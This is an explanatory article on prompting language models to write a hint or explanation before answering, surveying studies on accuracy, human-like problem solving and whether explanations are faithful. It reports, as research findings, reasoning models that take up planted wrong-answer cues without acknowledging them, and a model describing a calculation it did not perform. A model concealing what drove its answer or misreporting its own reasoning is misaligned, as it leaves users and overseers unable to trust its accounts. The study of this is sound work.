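# Hint-first and explanation-first prompting of language models: accuracy, likeness to human problem solving, and after-the-fact explanations

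## What it means for a model to explain or hint before it answers

In hint-first prompting, the user tells a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write a short hint towards the solution of a problem and then solve it. In explanation-first prompting, the user tells the model to explain the problem, or its reasoning about the problem, and then answer. The *first step* is whatever the model has to write before its answer. People add one mostly to get more right answers, and sometimes to get reasoning they can inspect.

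### Why the order of the text matters

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. If the tokens are $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the probability of the whole sequence is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

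Each factor depends only on tokens further to the left. Models that work this way are *autoregressive*.

Now write $Q$ for the prompt, $R$ for an explanation and $A$ for the answer. If the explanation comes first, the reply has probability $p(R\mid Q)\,p(A\mid Q,R)$, and the answer depends on the explanation. If the answer comes first, the reply has probability $p(A\mid Q)\,p(R\mid Q,A)$, and $R$ is missing from the term for $A$. A later explanation may be excellent, or may even contradict the answer, but it cannot alter it. (The *instruction* to explain afterwards sits in $Q$, so it can still shift the answer a little. And a model can always write a correction at the end, which is then a second answer with an explanation in front of it.)

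In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with a question, the steps of its solution and the answer. They called the steps, written in ordinary language, a *chain of thought*. On a benchmark of mathematical word problems, Google's LaMDA model solved 6.5% with direct answering, meaning no written reasoning beforehand, 14.3% with the chain of thought before the answer, and 6.1% with it after the answer. On a toy task, joining the last letters of two words, the model solved 5.8% with direct answering, 77.5% with the steps first and 0% with the steps last.

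LaMDA is a weak model by today's standards, but the order also mattered for a newer one. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, hid a few numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and asked for the result of a formula that used them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small autoregressive model, got 91.8% right when it had to list the numbers and reason before answering, but only 29.4% when it had to answer first and give the reasoning and numbers afterwards.

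The content of the early text also matters. Wei and colleagues had LaMDA write a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem needed, before answering. It scored 6.4%, no better than when it answered directly, so extra tokens alone didn't help, at least in that model. A chain of thought can also lower accuracy. On a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it reduced LaMDA's score from 25.5% to 20.6%.

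Text diffusion models are an exception to the left-to-right rule. They start from a block of random or blank tokens and revise the whole block repeatedly, so a token near the end can influence one near the beginning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studied a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind and noted that most leading systems are still autoregressive. In the hidden-numbers test, the score of LLaDA, a diffusion model, fell only from 69.0% to 57.3% when the answer had to come first, but it was well below Qwen's when the reasoning came first.

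### One problem under four prompts

Here is a short problem that is easy to get wrong. *A jacket costs 80 euros. The shop cuts the price by 25%, then raises the new price by 25%. What does the jacket cost now?* The table gives four instructions a user might add, with a made-up reply to each.

| Order | Instruction | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Give only the final price. | 80 euros. |
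| Answer, then explanation | State the final price first, then explain it. | 80 euros. The shop takes off 25% and puts 25% back on, so the price returns to where it began. |
| Explanation, then answer | Explain what happens to the price at each step, then state the final price. | A quarter of 80 is 20, so the sale price is 60. A quarter of 60 is 15, so the price rises to 75. Answer: 75 euros. |
| Hint, then solution | Write a one-sentence hint that does not give the answer. Then use it to solve the problem. | Hint: the rise is a quarter of the sale price, not of the original price. Solution: the sale price is 60, a quarter of 60 is 15, and 60 + 15 = 75. Answer: 75 euros. |

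A strong current model would very likely reach 75 under all four instructions, but they differ in where the model has to do the work. When it answers directly, the model must get from the question to the price within the computation that produces the answer's first token. With the explanation-first prompt, it has already written the intermediate result, 60, before it starts the easy last step.

The problem with the answer-then-explanation reply is that once the model has written "80 euros", it conditions every later token on that answer, so sentences that support 80 become likely continuations. The result is a *post hoc explanation*, which reads smoothly but had no part in producing the answer, because the model wrote it after the answer was in effect settled.

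In a hint-first reply, the model writes a hint, then the working, then the answer. The reply is therefore a chain of thought with an extra sentence at the front. If hint-first prompting beats direct answering, the improvement may come entirely from the working.

The order must also be strict for the labels to be accurate. In the answer-first prompt that Yu and colleagues used on ordinary mathematics problems, the reply had to begin with the heading "Answer:". With even one sentence of working before the number, the prompt would no longer have been answer-first.

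### Models that reason without being told to

Developers train a *reasoning model* to write a long chain of thought by default before it replies. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek used a fixed template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The training rewarded correct answers and the right format, with equal weight, and placed no constraint on what the reasoning contained. Over the run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning kept getting longer.

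That reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released version, DeepSeek added training examples in a more conversational, human style and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. The released model's readable style came from this training, so it isn't evidence of how the model finds its answers.

Users can no longer switch off reasoning in several of the newest commercial models. OpenAI's developer guide lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the models that reject a request for no reasoning, and the company does not show the reasoning tokens to the developers who pay for them. According to Anthropic, its Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 also reject the "disabled" setting, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts it except at the highest effort levels. Asking the model in the prompt not to reason is less dependable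 than using the setting. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating." to a message, but warns that this does not reliably reduce reasoning on Haiku 5.5.

This changes what the four prompts do. On a reasoning model they shape the visible reply, and a hidden chain of thought may already have run before that reply starts. An answer in the first line can then rest on pages of working, so the drop in accuracy that Qwen showed when it answered first should mostly disappear. If the model has worked out 75 in its hidden reasoning and then writes "Hint: the rise is a quarter of the sale price", the hint is for the reader and did not help the model find the answer. This won't always happen, since some OpenAI models can write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, but the order of the visible reply no longer reliably shows the order in which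 the model worked.

A model can start forming an answer before writing it, even without a hidden chain of thought. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to finish a rhyming couplet, a candidate for the last word ("rabbit") was active before it began the line. When the researchers suppressed that candidate, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily compute, the model sometimes described a calculation and gave a result, but the researchers found no trace of any such calculation in its internal activity. Text written before an answer could have shaped it, unlike text written after, but whether it did has to be tested.

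### Two meanings of "hint"

Anyone who searches the literature for "hints" and language models will find two bodies of work that have little to do with each other.

The older meaning comes from teaching. *Navigating the Landscape of Hint Generation Research* (2024) starts from a formal definition. For a question $q$ with correct answer $a$, a text $h$ is a hint if

$$P(a\mid q,h)-P(a\mid q)>\epsilon$$

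where $P$ is the probability that a person gives the answer and $\epsilon$ is some positive threshold. The review finds this too thin, because the inequality would accept the answer itself as a hint, and it adds that a hint must not contain the answer and must suit what the learner is trying to achieve.

*Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) asked people which metal is most abundant in the earth's crust. One hint told them to think of the metals in foil and cans, and another said that the name starts with A. Both raise the chance of "aluminium", but the letter gives no understanding of the subject, and participants disagreed about whether such hints were any good. Tutoring systems use the word "hint" more broadly. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) includes hints about the next step, hints about overall strategy, and "bottom-out"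 hints, which give a stuck student the answer or the final step. The stricter definition makes more sense for hint-first prompting, since a hint that gives away the answer leaves nothing to solve.

When the learner is a model, the inequality can be measured by subtracting accuracy without the hint from accuracy with it. A *supplied hint*, written by a person or another model, can add knowledge that the model lacks, as a teacher's hint can for a pupil. A *self-generated hint* is written by the same model that will solve the problem, so it can only bring out what that model could already produce.

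The newer meaning comes from tests of honesty. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, first plainly and then with a suggestion that favoured a randomly chosen wrong option. One version presented that option as the belief of a Stanford professor, and another presented it as the answer in a key accessed without authorisation. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the suggested option, Young checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the suggestion. An AI judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of these cases, and a different classification method found one in 82.6%.

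Young and many other papers call these suggestions hints, but *planted cue* is a clearer name. A planted cue offers an answer, here always a false one, to test whether the model admits to using it. A pointer towards the solution, such as "mind which price the 25% refers to", contains no answer and isn't used to test the model's honesty. Findings that models conceal the hints they use are therefore about planted cues, and don't show whether it helps to have a model write a pointer before it starts.

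### Three questions that need separate answers

To test whether giving an explanation or hint first makes a model's answers more accurate, researchers have to compare the share of correct answers with and without that step across many problems, because a single reply can't show the difference.

*Human alignment of problem solving* means how closely a model matches people in its answers and errors, in which problems are hard for it, or in the steps it takes. A model can match people in one of these ways but not in another. The term does not refer to sharing human values, which is the more common sense of "alignment" in AI. The idea that explaining first might bring a model closer to people comes partly from research on students who explain material to themselves. A closer match does not necessarily make a model more accurate, since many people would wrongly say that the jacket costs 80 euros.

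An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what produced the answer, even if that includes mistakes. A clearly reasoned explanation is unfaithful if something else produced the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) observes that advances in chain-of-thought prompting have mostly concerned performance. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that for them "interpretability is just a side effect". Young points out that accuracy and faithfulness are separate measurements. Errors in a benchmark's answer key distort every accuracy score computed from it, but they don't affect the faithfulness scores, which depend only on whether a model acknowledged the planted cue.

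An invented case shows that a model can have some of the three without the others. Two models get the jacket problem with an explanation-first prompt. Model A writes out the steps, 60 and then 75, and answers 75, but that answer comes from its training data, where this puzzle was common. When the starting price is 96 euros instead, Model A correctly writes that the sale price is 72 and the rise is 18, but still answers 75. Model B writes that a quarter off and a quarter on cancel out, and answers 80. If someone replaces that sentence with one saying that the two quarters are of different prices, Model B answers 75.

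Model A answers the original problem correctly, but without working out the price as a person new to the puzzle would have to, and its explanation is unfaithful. Model B makes the mistake a hurried shopper would make, and its explanation is faithful. Model A scores higher on an accuracy test of the original problem, but Model B is more useful to a researcher who wants to simulate shoppers or an engineer who reads explanations to find out why a system fails.

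Real models do this too, though less neatly. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, it correctly answered 95. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum, a parallel path worked out the last digit, and the two combined. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers caution that their tools capture only a fraction of what happens in the model, so the computation may involve more than these two paths. They tentatively explain the mismatch by suggesting that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the sums.

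## Choosing what the model writes before its answer

An instruction to explain first doesn't specify what the explanation should contain. The model could recall facts, state a general rule, describe the question in neutral terms or reconsider an earlier answer, and each suits a different kind of mistake. Recalling facts can help when the model has learned a relevant fact but leaves it out of its answer, though it does little when the model multiplies wrongly. Reading some of the model's wrong answers before choosing a first step can show what they are missing.

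*Hint-before-Solving Prompting* (Fu et al., 2024) gives this example. A person works 35 hours a week at 20 dollars an hour in one job and 15 hours a week at 30 dollars an hour in another, for 50 weeks a year. What is their annual salary?

The first job pays 20 × 35 = 700 dollars a week and the second pays 30 × 15 = 450. Together that is 1,150 dollars a week, and 1,150 × 50 = 57,500 dollars a year. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model left out the hourly pay. Without it, hours times weeks gives 1,750 for the first job and 750 for the second, but those are numbers of hours, and no sum of them is a salary. When the model wrote a hint before its working, it included the hourly pay and reached 57,500. The hint prevented an omission in a problem whose arithmetic is easy. (One example can't prove that the hint was responsible, since a second attempt without it might also have succeeded.)

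The table shows six kinds of first step on this problem. The instructions and replies are made up, in the style of published prompts.

| First step | Instruction | What the model might write first |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Write a one-sentence hint that does not give the answer, then solve the problem. | Turn each job's hours into dollars before adding the two jobs together. |
| Recalled facts | Write down any facts that would help, then answer. | A salary is an amount of money, and hourly workers earn their rate for every hour they work. |
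| General principle | State the principle behind the problem, then apply it. | Total pay is the sum, over all jobs, of rate times time. |
| Neutral description | List everything the problem gives you, without working anything out. Then solve it. | Job one: 20 dollars an hour, 35 hours a week. Job two: 30 dollars an hour, 15 hours a week. Both last 50 weeks. Wanted: pay for the year. |
| Earlier answer | Your previous answer was 2,500. Answer the question again. | 2,500 is the number of hours in the year, so the hourly pay is missing. |
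| Possible stereotypes | Point out any assumption about people that the question does not support, then answer. | The question invites no such assumption. |

The first five replies all include the hourly pay, so an improvement after any one of them wouldn't show that its form was the cause. Models can also write worked examples for themselves, as in *SELF-EXPLAIN*.

### A hint

Fu and colleagues assumed that language models hold a lot of knowledge they fail to use. They reasoned that if a model first writes down the key idea or the relevant knowledge, its solution should be more coherent. They tested this on six datasets with four models that anyone can download. Newer models have long overtaken these four, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

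The main comparison was between a chain of thought alone and one with a hint in front, so both versions included the working. With the hint, average accuracy rose from 44.6% to 45.8% for the weakest model, from 54.9% to 56.7% and from 65.7% to 67.7% for the two in the middle, and from 70.9% to 74.6% for the strongest. A variant in which the model wrote the hint in one call and received it back in a separate call to solve the problem did about as well.

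However, hints lowered average accuracy with Plan-and-Solve prompts, which tell the model to make a plan and then carry it out. Perhaps the plan already served the same purpose, so the hint only added text. On MATH, a set of competition problems that was hard for models at the time, only the strongest model gained clearly, from 27.0% to 28.6%. Fu and colleagues concluded that the method fails on challenging tasks with weak models such as Llama 2 7B. The more capable models did improve a lot on difficult topics under *self-consistency*, in which a model writes several solutions and the most common answer is chosen.

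The paper's headline gain is much larger, at 9.7, but GPT-4 wrote those hints and the open model only had to use them. One caption calls the 9.7 a relative gain, but the tables show it is in percentage points. From a starting accuracy of 65.7%, for example, a gain of 9.7 points would give 75.4%, while a relative gain of 9.7% would give only 72.1%. The conclusion also mentions gains of up to 12.8 from high-quality hints. For a model that will write its own hints, the gain of 1.2 to 3.7 points in the main comparison is more relevant.

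Fu and colleagues also trained Llemma-7B, a small mathematical model, on hint-first solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It scored 64.3%, compared with 63.9% for WizardMath-13B and 57.1% for GPT-3.5. These are different models with different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hints.

Other evidence suggests that a pointer helps little without the working that follows it. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared four set-ups on GSM8K. GPT-4o mini scored 32.8% with direct answering and 39.3% when it wrote a plan and then answered directly. It scored 94.2% with a chain of thought and 92.0% with a plan followed by a chain of thought. Adding the plan lowered the chain-of-thought score of all four models, by between 1.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 11.2 for Mistral 7B. On a harder version of the same problems, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.6 points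 to a gain of 1.9. These plans were formal enough for a software tool to execute, so they were more rigid than a one-sentence hint. Still, the results suggest that the opening pointer probably accounts for little of the gain from switching from direct answering to a hint-first prompt.

Hints usually fail because they are too vague to use. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested small models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model its own wrong solution and the correct answer, asked it for a hint that did not reveal the answer, and then had it try again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average. Even this may overstate the benefit of the hints, because the models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so a lucky second attempt could raise the score but nothing could lower it. The researchers read the hints and found them too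 general, illogical or empty. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, often because the model had started repeating itself or inventing additional parts of the problem.

Longer texts sometimes help more than shorter ones. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) had models solve problems with the help of short texts called abstractions, which contain a useful technique, an intermediate result or a warning about a common trap. Detailed abstractions helped, provided that a strong model had written them and the solver could follow instructions well enough to use them, but abstractions of only a few words did not. Qu and colleagues found that neither writing nor using abstractions "arises naturally", so they trained one model to write them and another to solve problems with them. The findings on length are consistent with each other if the benefit depends on the amount of usable content,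 which rises with length when a strong model writes the text but often doesn't when a small model does.

### Recalled facts

In *generated-knowledge prompting*, a model writes down facts related to the question, and those facts then go into the prompt for the answer. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 the instruction "Generate some knowledge about the input", followed by five examples written by people. Their rule for these examples, which is still useful, was that a statement should help the model work out the answer without simply giving it. For a question about how many wings penguins have, a good statement is that birds have two wings and a penguin is a kind of bird, because the model can then deduce the answer instead of having to remember it. "Penguins have two wings" is a poor statement because it simply answers the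 question.

GPT-3 produced up to 20 statements per question. A second model, usually a version of Google's T5, then answered the question without any statement and again with each statement in turn, and the researchers kept the answer to which it gave the highest probability. If $q$ is the question, $k_1,\dots,k_M$ are the statements and $k_0$ is an empty text, the chosen answer is

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a}\;\max_{0\le m\le M} p(a\mid k_m,q)$$

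Recalled facts raised accuracy from 64.1% to 72.5% on a test of numerical common sense and from 44.9% to 55.0% on school science questions. The gains were smaller when the answering model had already been trained on the task. On one set of everyday questions, recalled facts raised accuracy from 39.9% to 47.3%, while random sentences from GPT-3 reduced it to 21.8%. When GPT-3 supplied both the facts and the answers, accuracy on the numerical test still rose by 9.0%, so the benefit didn't depend on using a larger model's facts to help a smaller one.

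A false statement can mislead the model. The formula above increases this risk because it selects the statement that makes the model most confident, whether or not it is true. Two experts judged a sample of statements that had changed T5's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and found 83% of them factually correct. Of the statements that had misled the model and that the experts judged harmful, 86% were false.

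Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested the same mechanism in a reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on factual questions that mostly need no intermediate steps. They extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. Without reasoning or these facts, the model had named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. Given a list of the earlier kings, it correctly named Birendra. Over repeated attempts, facts helped the model find correct answers more than meaningless text of similar length did.

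That control matters because meaningless text also improved accuracy. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, it scored 26.2% on one set of questions, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. LaMDA had not improved with its row of dots in 2022. So with a modern reasoning model, part of the improvement after a first step can come from the extra computation, whatever the text contains.

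Gekhman and colleagues also used a model with search to check each recalled fact. On the same questions, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of attempts whose facts were all true and 26.4% of attempts with at least one false fact. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so they also compared attempts at the same question, and a gap remained. In a simulation, keeping only attempts that recalled facts, all of them true, raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. A user who wants that gain needs to check the facts with something other than the model that wrote them, because that model will usually treat a false fact as true.

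### A general principle

*Step-back prompting* has the model move from the particular question to a more general one. In *Take a Step Back*, Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2023) called the model twice for each physics or chemistry problem. In the first call, they gave it examples and asked it to extract the concepts and principles involved. In the second, they gave it the problem and those principles and asked it to follow the principles to solve the problem step by step.

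One of their problems is to find what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas if its temperature doubles and its volume grows by a factor of 8. The principle is the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, where $P$ is pressure, $V$ volume, $T$ temperature, $n$ the amount of gas and $R$ a constant. Rearranging gives $P=nRT/V$, so the pressure is multiplied by 2/8 and falls to a quarter of its original value. A model that starts from the numbers can lose track of which quantity divides which. For factual questions, the model first writes a broader question. To find out which school Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954, it starts with a question about her whole education, which is easier to look up.

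Google's PaLM 2-L, the model in the main experiments, scored 66.4% on high-school physics with a plain prompt, 65% when told to think step by step, and 73.2% with step-back prompting. In chemistry, the three scores were 70.9%, 75.3% and 81.8%. Step-back prompting helped GPT-4 much less. Compared with step-by-step prompting, it raised GPT-4's score by 1.6 points in physics, which is two or three questions out of 151, and by 0.3 points in chemistry. For questions about people and dates, the researchers added a search for relevant text. Search alone raised accuracy on one set from 41.5% to 57.4%, and adding the broader question raised it to 68.7%. Part of that benefit comes from sending a better query to the search system, so a user without a search system won't get that part.

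The model usually fails by stating the right principle and then misapplying it. Zheng, Mishra and colleagues classified the remaining physics errors and found that over 90% arose after the model had stated the principle, mostly in reasoning or arithmetic. One example taught the model to name principles, and more examples brought no improvement. A more elaborate request for principles is therefore unlikely to help much, and effort is better spent checking the calculation.

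Step-back prompting doesn't help when a question has no useful principle behind it. On GSM8K, it scored 84.3%, compared with 84.4% for the instruction to think step by step. The researchers suggest that the principles in those problems, such as addition and subtraction, are too simple to need stating. Asking a more general question first also doesn't help the model answer who was president in a given year.

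### A neutral description

Stating a principle first requires the model to judge early what kind of problem it faces, while starting with a neutral description lets it postpone that judgement. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles for models that take images as well as text, includes a *describe-then-solve* prompt that tells the model to describe the image "as if explaining it to a non-sighted reader". The model must describe every panel, object, attribute and answer option without inferring the rule or the answer. It then reasons and picks one of four options in the same generation.

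The prompt is meant to separate mistakes in reading the image from mistakes in reasoning. Suppose the third panel contains four triangles. If the model describes three and answers incorrectly, it probably misread the image. If it describes the panel accurately and still answers incorrectly, the fault more likely lies in its reasoning. Someone who sees only the letter of the chosen option can't tell these cases apart.

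A description may also improve accuracy because the model records the details before interpreting them. Once a model has written that a sequence rotates clockwise, it can more easily misdescribe a later panel that doesn't fit. The same idea works for text. In the salary problem, a list of the quantities would have included both hourly rates.

When a model is told to describe a problem before inferring anything, the typical failure is misreporting a detail, because the rest of the answer depends on the description. An accurate description can also be useless, since listing the shapes in a puzzle doesn't help a model that can't find the rule. A model told to postpone inference can still settle on an answer while it is describing, and then mention mainly the details that fit that answer.

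The diagnosis is also limited because the model still has access to the image while it reasons, so it can reach the right answer from details that it left out of the description or got wrong. A stricter check would pass only the description to a second call and test whether the puzzle is still solvable.

### The model's own earlier answers

In *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) first have the model answer a question using an ordinary chain of thought. They then add that answer to the question, in a remark such as "The answer is near to 6", and have the model solve it again. If the new answer differs, they add it to the remark and repeat until two answers in a row agree. They call the earlier answers hints, but these are closer to planted cues, except that they come from the model itself and are meant to improve accuracy.

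The candidate answer is supposed to make the model take a second look at the problem, like a person checking a sum. To keep the model from copying the candidate, the prompt includes worked examples in which the candidate is right and others in which it is wrong. The solutions in both kinds of example reach the correct answer.

With text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, and a prompt whose worked examples had many steps, the method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 67.0% to 71.6%. With GPT-4, it added 0.6 points on GSM8K, from 94.9% before any answer was fed back to 95.5%. The abstract reports a larger gain, from 92% to 95.5%, because it starts from the previous best published score. On MATH, the method raised GPT-4's accuracy by 3.5 points, from 50.4% to 53.9%. Each question needs at least two calls to the model, and GPT-4 needed 2.8 on average on MATH.

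How much a second attempt helps depends on the first answer and on whether the model works the problem out again. Zheng, Liu and colleagues had text-davinci-003 answer without working, then gave it those answers with the many-step prompt. Only about 16% of the first answers were correct, and the final score was 65.5%, slightly below the 67.0% from the many-step prompt alone. When they instead passed the many-step prompt's answers to a prompt without working, the score fell to 60.3%, so the model had changed a fair number of correct answers to wrong ones.

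An earlier answer can also mislead a stronger model. *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) took questions on which GPT-3.5 had produced two conflicting answers and gave GPT-4 both answers, with a warning that they might be wrong. GPT-4's accuracy on these questions fell from 89.1% to 86.7% on GSM8K and from 77.4% to 72.7% on another dataset, but rose from 89.2% to 91.0% on a third. The losses came mainly from questions on which both of GPT-3.5's answers were wrong.

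A simpler version of the method is still used with reasoning models. The prompt, printed in *Scaling Up, Speeding Up*, repeats the question, states the assistant's previous answer and ends with "Please re-answer." In *Think Twice* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B improved from 80.3% to 83.1% on the 2024 AIME by the fourth round. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain averaged less than one problem and took several times the computation.

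The stopping rule deserves some suspicion because the two matching answers aren't independent. The model had the first answer in its prompt when it wrote the second, and if it repeats a wrong answer, the process stops at once. Solving the problem several times from scratch and comparing the results avoids this, though it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Stereotypes that a question might trigger

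A model sometimes answers incorrectly because it fills a gap in the question with an assumption about a group of people. In the explanation version of *zero-shot self-debiasing*, the model must identify invalid assumptions before it answers. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contains no worked examples.

*Self-Debiasing Large Language Models* (Gallegos et al., 2024) tested the method on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a benchmark that covers nine characteristics, including age, disability and religion. For example, a passage might mention a grandmother and her grandson in a phone shop, followed by a question about which of them was struggling with the phone. The correct answer is that it can't be determined, because the passage doesn't give enough information. Naming the stereotype first is supposed to stop the model from using it as evidence.

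The researchers measured the result with a bias score. If ACC is the share of correct answers, $m$ is the number of answers other than "unknown", and $n$ is the number of those that follow the stereotype, then

$$\text{BIAS}=(1-\text{ACC})\left(\frac{2n}{m}-1\right)$$

The score runs from −1, when every answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every answer follows it. Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions. Of the other 20 answers, 15 follow the stereotype and 5 go against it. The score is 0.2 × (2 × 15/20 − 1) = 0.1. If the 20 errors had split evenly, the score would have been 0, the same as for a model that made no errors, so a bias score should be reported with accuracy.

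*Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) applied the method to several collections of stereotypes, using questions about which country goes with a given attribute. Explaining first reduced the bias score by 95% on BBQ but by 43% on LACES, the new collection built with Latin American communities. The method may have done worse on LACES because its stereotypes are less familiar, and a model can't point out a stereotype that it doesn't recognise.

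A second version lets the model answer first and then tells it to remove any bias from its answer. This reduced bias by an average of 76% across the benchmarks, compared with 75% for explaining first, and did better on LACES, at 54%. Since the order made so little difference, much of the effect may come from telling the model to look for bias.

The typical failure is too much caution. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), prompts of this kind, including self-debiasing, made models more accurate on BBQ's ambiguous questions but much less accurate on questions that the passage answered. If the passage says that the grandson asked the assistant to explain the phone, "it can't be determined" is wrong. This first step needs testing on both kinds of question, because a model that always refuses to choose gets a perfect score on the ambiguous ones.

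## Deciding where the hint comes from and how it is passed on

In the simplest arrangement, the model writes a hint and then answers the question in the same reply. Alternatively, one call can produce the hint, and a second call, which starts afresh, receives the question with the hint pasted in. Another model or a person can also write the hint for the second call.

### One call or two

The split made little difference to the hints that Fu and colleagues tested, but it mattered in two other experiments, in opposite directions.

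In *Not the Example, but the Process* (2026), Gwak and colleagues had models invent a practice problem to help with a test question. In the integrated version, the model created and answered the practice problem, then answered the test question, all in one reply. In the decoupled version, one call created the practice problem and its answer, and another call received both as an example. On MATH, GPT-4o scored 37.9% with the integrated prompt, 32.6% with the decoupled prompt, and 33.3% with no practice problem.

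When the model answers the test question, it can draw only on the text so far, so the versions must differ in what surrounds the example. In a single call, the model writes the practice problem after reading the test question. A ready-made example usually comes before the question, so the model processes it without knowing what the question will be. This difference in order may be enough to explain the gap, though the paper's title attributes it to the process of creating the example.

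All three scores are very low for GPT-4o, given that the older GPT-4 scored 50.4% on MATH with a chain of thought in tests by Zheng, Liu and colleagues. The prompts in the appendix may explain this. The prompt for creating the practice problem limits the output to "only the question and correct final answer". In a sample reply to the integrated prompt, the model asks how many ways there are to put 4 distinguishable balls into 2 distinguishable boxes and answers 16. It then answers the test question, which has 5 balls and 3 boxes, with 243. Both answers are right ($2^4$ and $3^5$), but the model shows no working. The experiment therefore compares ways of answering with almost no reasoning, where one small related result may help. It doesn't show that a practice problem adds anything to a chain of thought, let alone to a reasoning model.

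An older experiment favours splitting the work into two prompts. In *LLMs can Find Mathematical Reasoning Mistakes by Pedagogical Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 checked someone else's solution step by step. It first wrote what a correct next step should involve, and only then compared this with the step in the solution. When the researchers merged the two stages into one prompt, GPT-4 got worse at finding mistakes because it relied on the step it was supposed to judge.

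Whether to use one call or two depends on what should be in the model's context at each stage. Two calls make sense when the prompt contains something that shouldn't influence the first step, such as a candidate answer. Otherwise, a single call is cheaper and keeps the hint next to the question.

Using two calls also lets software check the hint before the solver sees it. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan gave small models the correct answer and had them write hints. They rejected any hint that gave the answer away and asked for another, up to three times. If that failed, they masked the answer. They warn that the filter may have missed subtler giveaways and rejected harmless hints.

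### Who writes the hint

Hossain, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HintMR*, compared several hint writers on the same competition mathematics problems. The solver received hints one at a time and extended its working after each. GPT-5.2 wrote one set of hints using the reference solution, or only the final answer for the 15 problems that had no written solution, and people checked and rewrote them. A small model, trained on such hints for 101 other problems, wrote another set from the problem and the working so far. A small model without this training wrote a third.

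The table gives the total results across all four groups of problems for one solver, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The trained hint writer was built from this model, so the untrained writer's hints were in effect self-generated.

| Who wrote the hints | What the writer worked from | Problems solved, out of 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 89 |
| Small model, untrained | Problem and working so far | 92 |
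| Small model, trained on GPT-5.2's hints | Problem and working so far | 121 |
| GPT-5.2, corrected by people | Reference solution or answer | 136 |

With the untrained hint writer's hints, the solver solved three more problems, which could easily be chance. This also suggests that the extra rounds of working didn't produce the larger gains, since the solver had those rounds with every set of hints. The trained hint writer solved only 81 of the problems on its own, fewer than the solver did, but with its hints the solver solved 121. A hint writer apparently doesn't have to be better at the problems than the solver, as long as it has learned what a useful next hint looks like.

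With other solvers, untrained hints sometimes lowered accuracy. On 75 olympiad-style problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 35 without hints, 27 with untrained hints and 59 with hints from GPT-5.2. However, GPT-5.2 wrote its hints from the solution and produced about eight per problem, enough to pass on a good part of that solution. The 59 therefore shows how much hints can help when their writer has the solution, which is more than GPT-5.2 could add to a problem it had to solve itself.

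Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, found a similar pattern with commercial models. The task was to calculate a person's tax from their details and the filing instructions. The solver wrote a draft, a small "advisor" model commented on it, and the solver revised it. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with an advisor trained by rewarding it whenever the solver's final answer was correct. With no further training, the same advisor raised GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%, a gain of 18.4 points (the abstract reports the relative gain, 27.4%). The test set had only 25 tax cases, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

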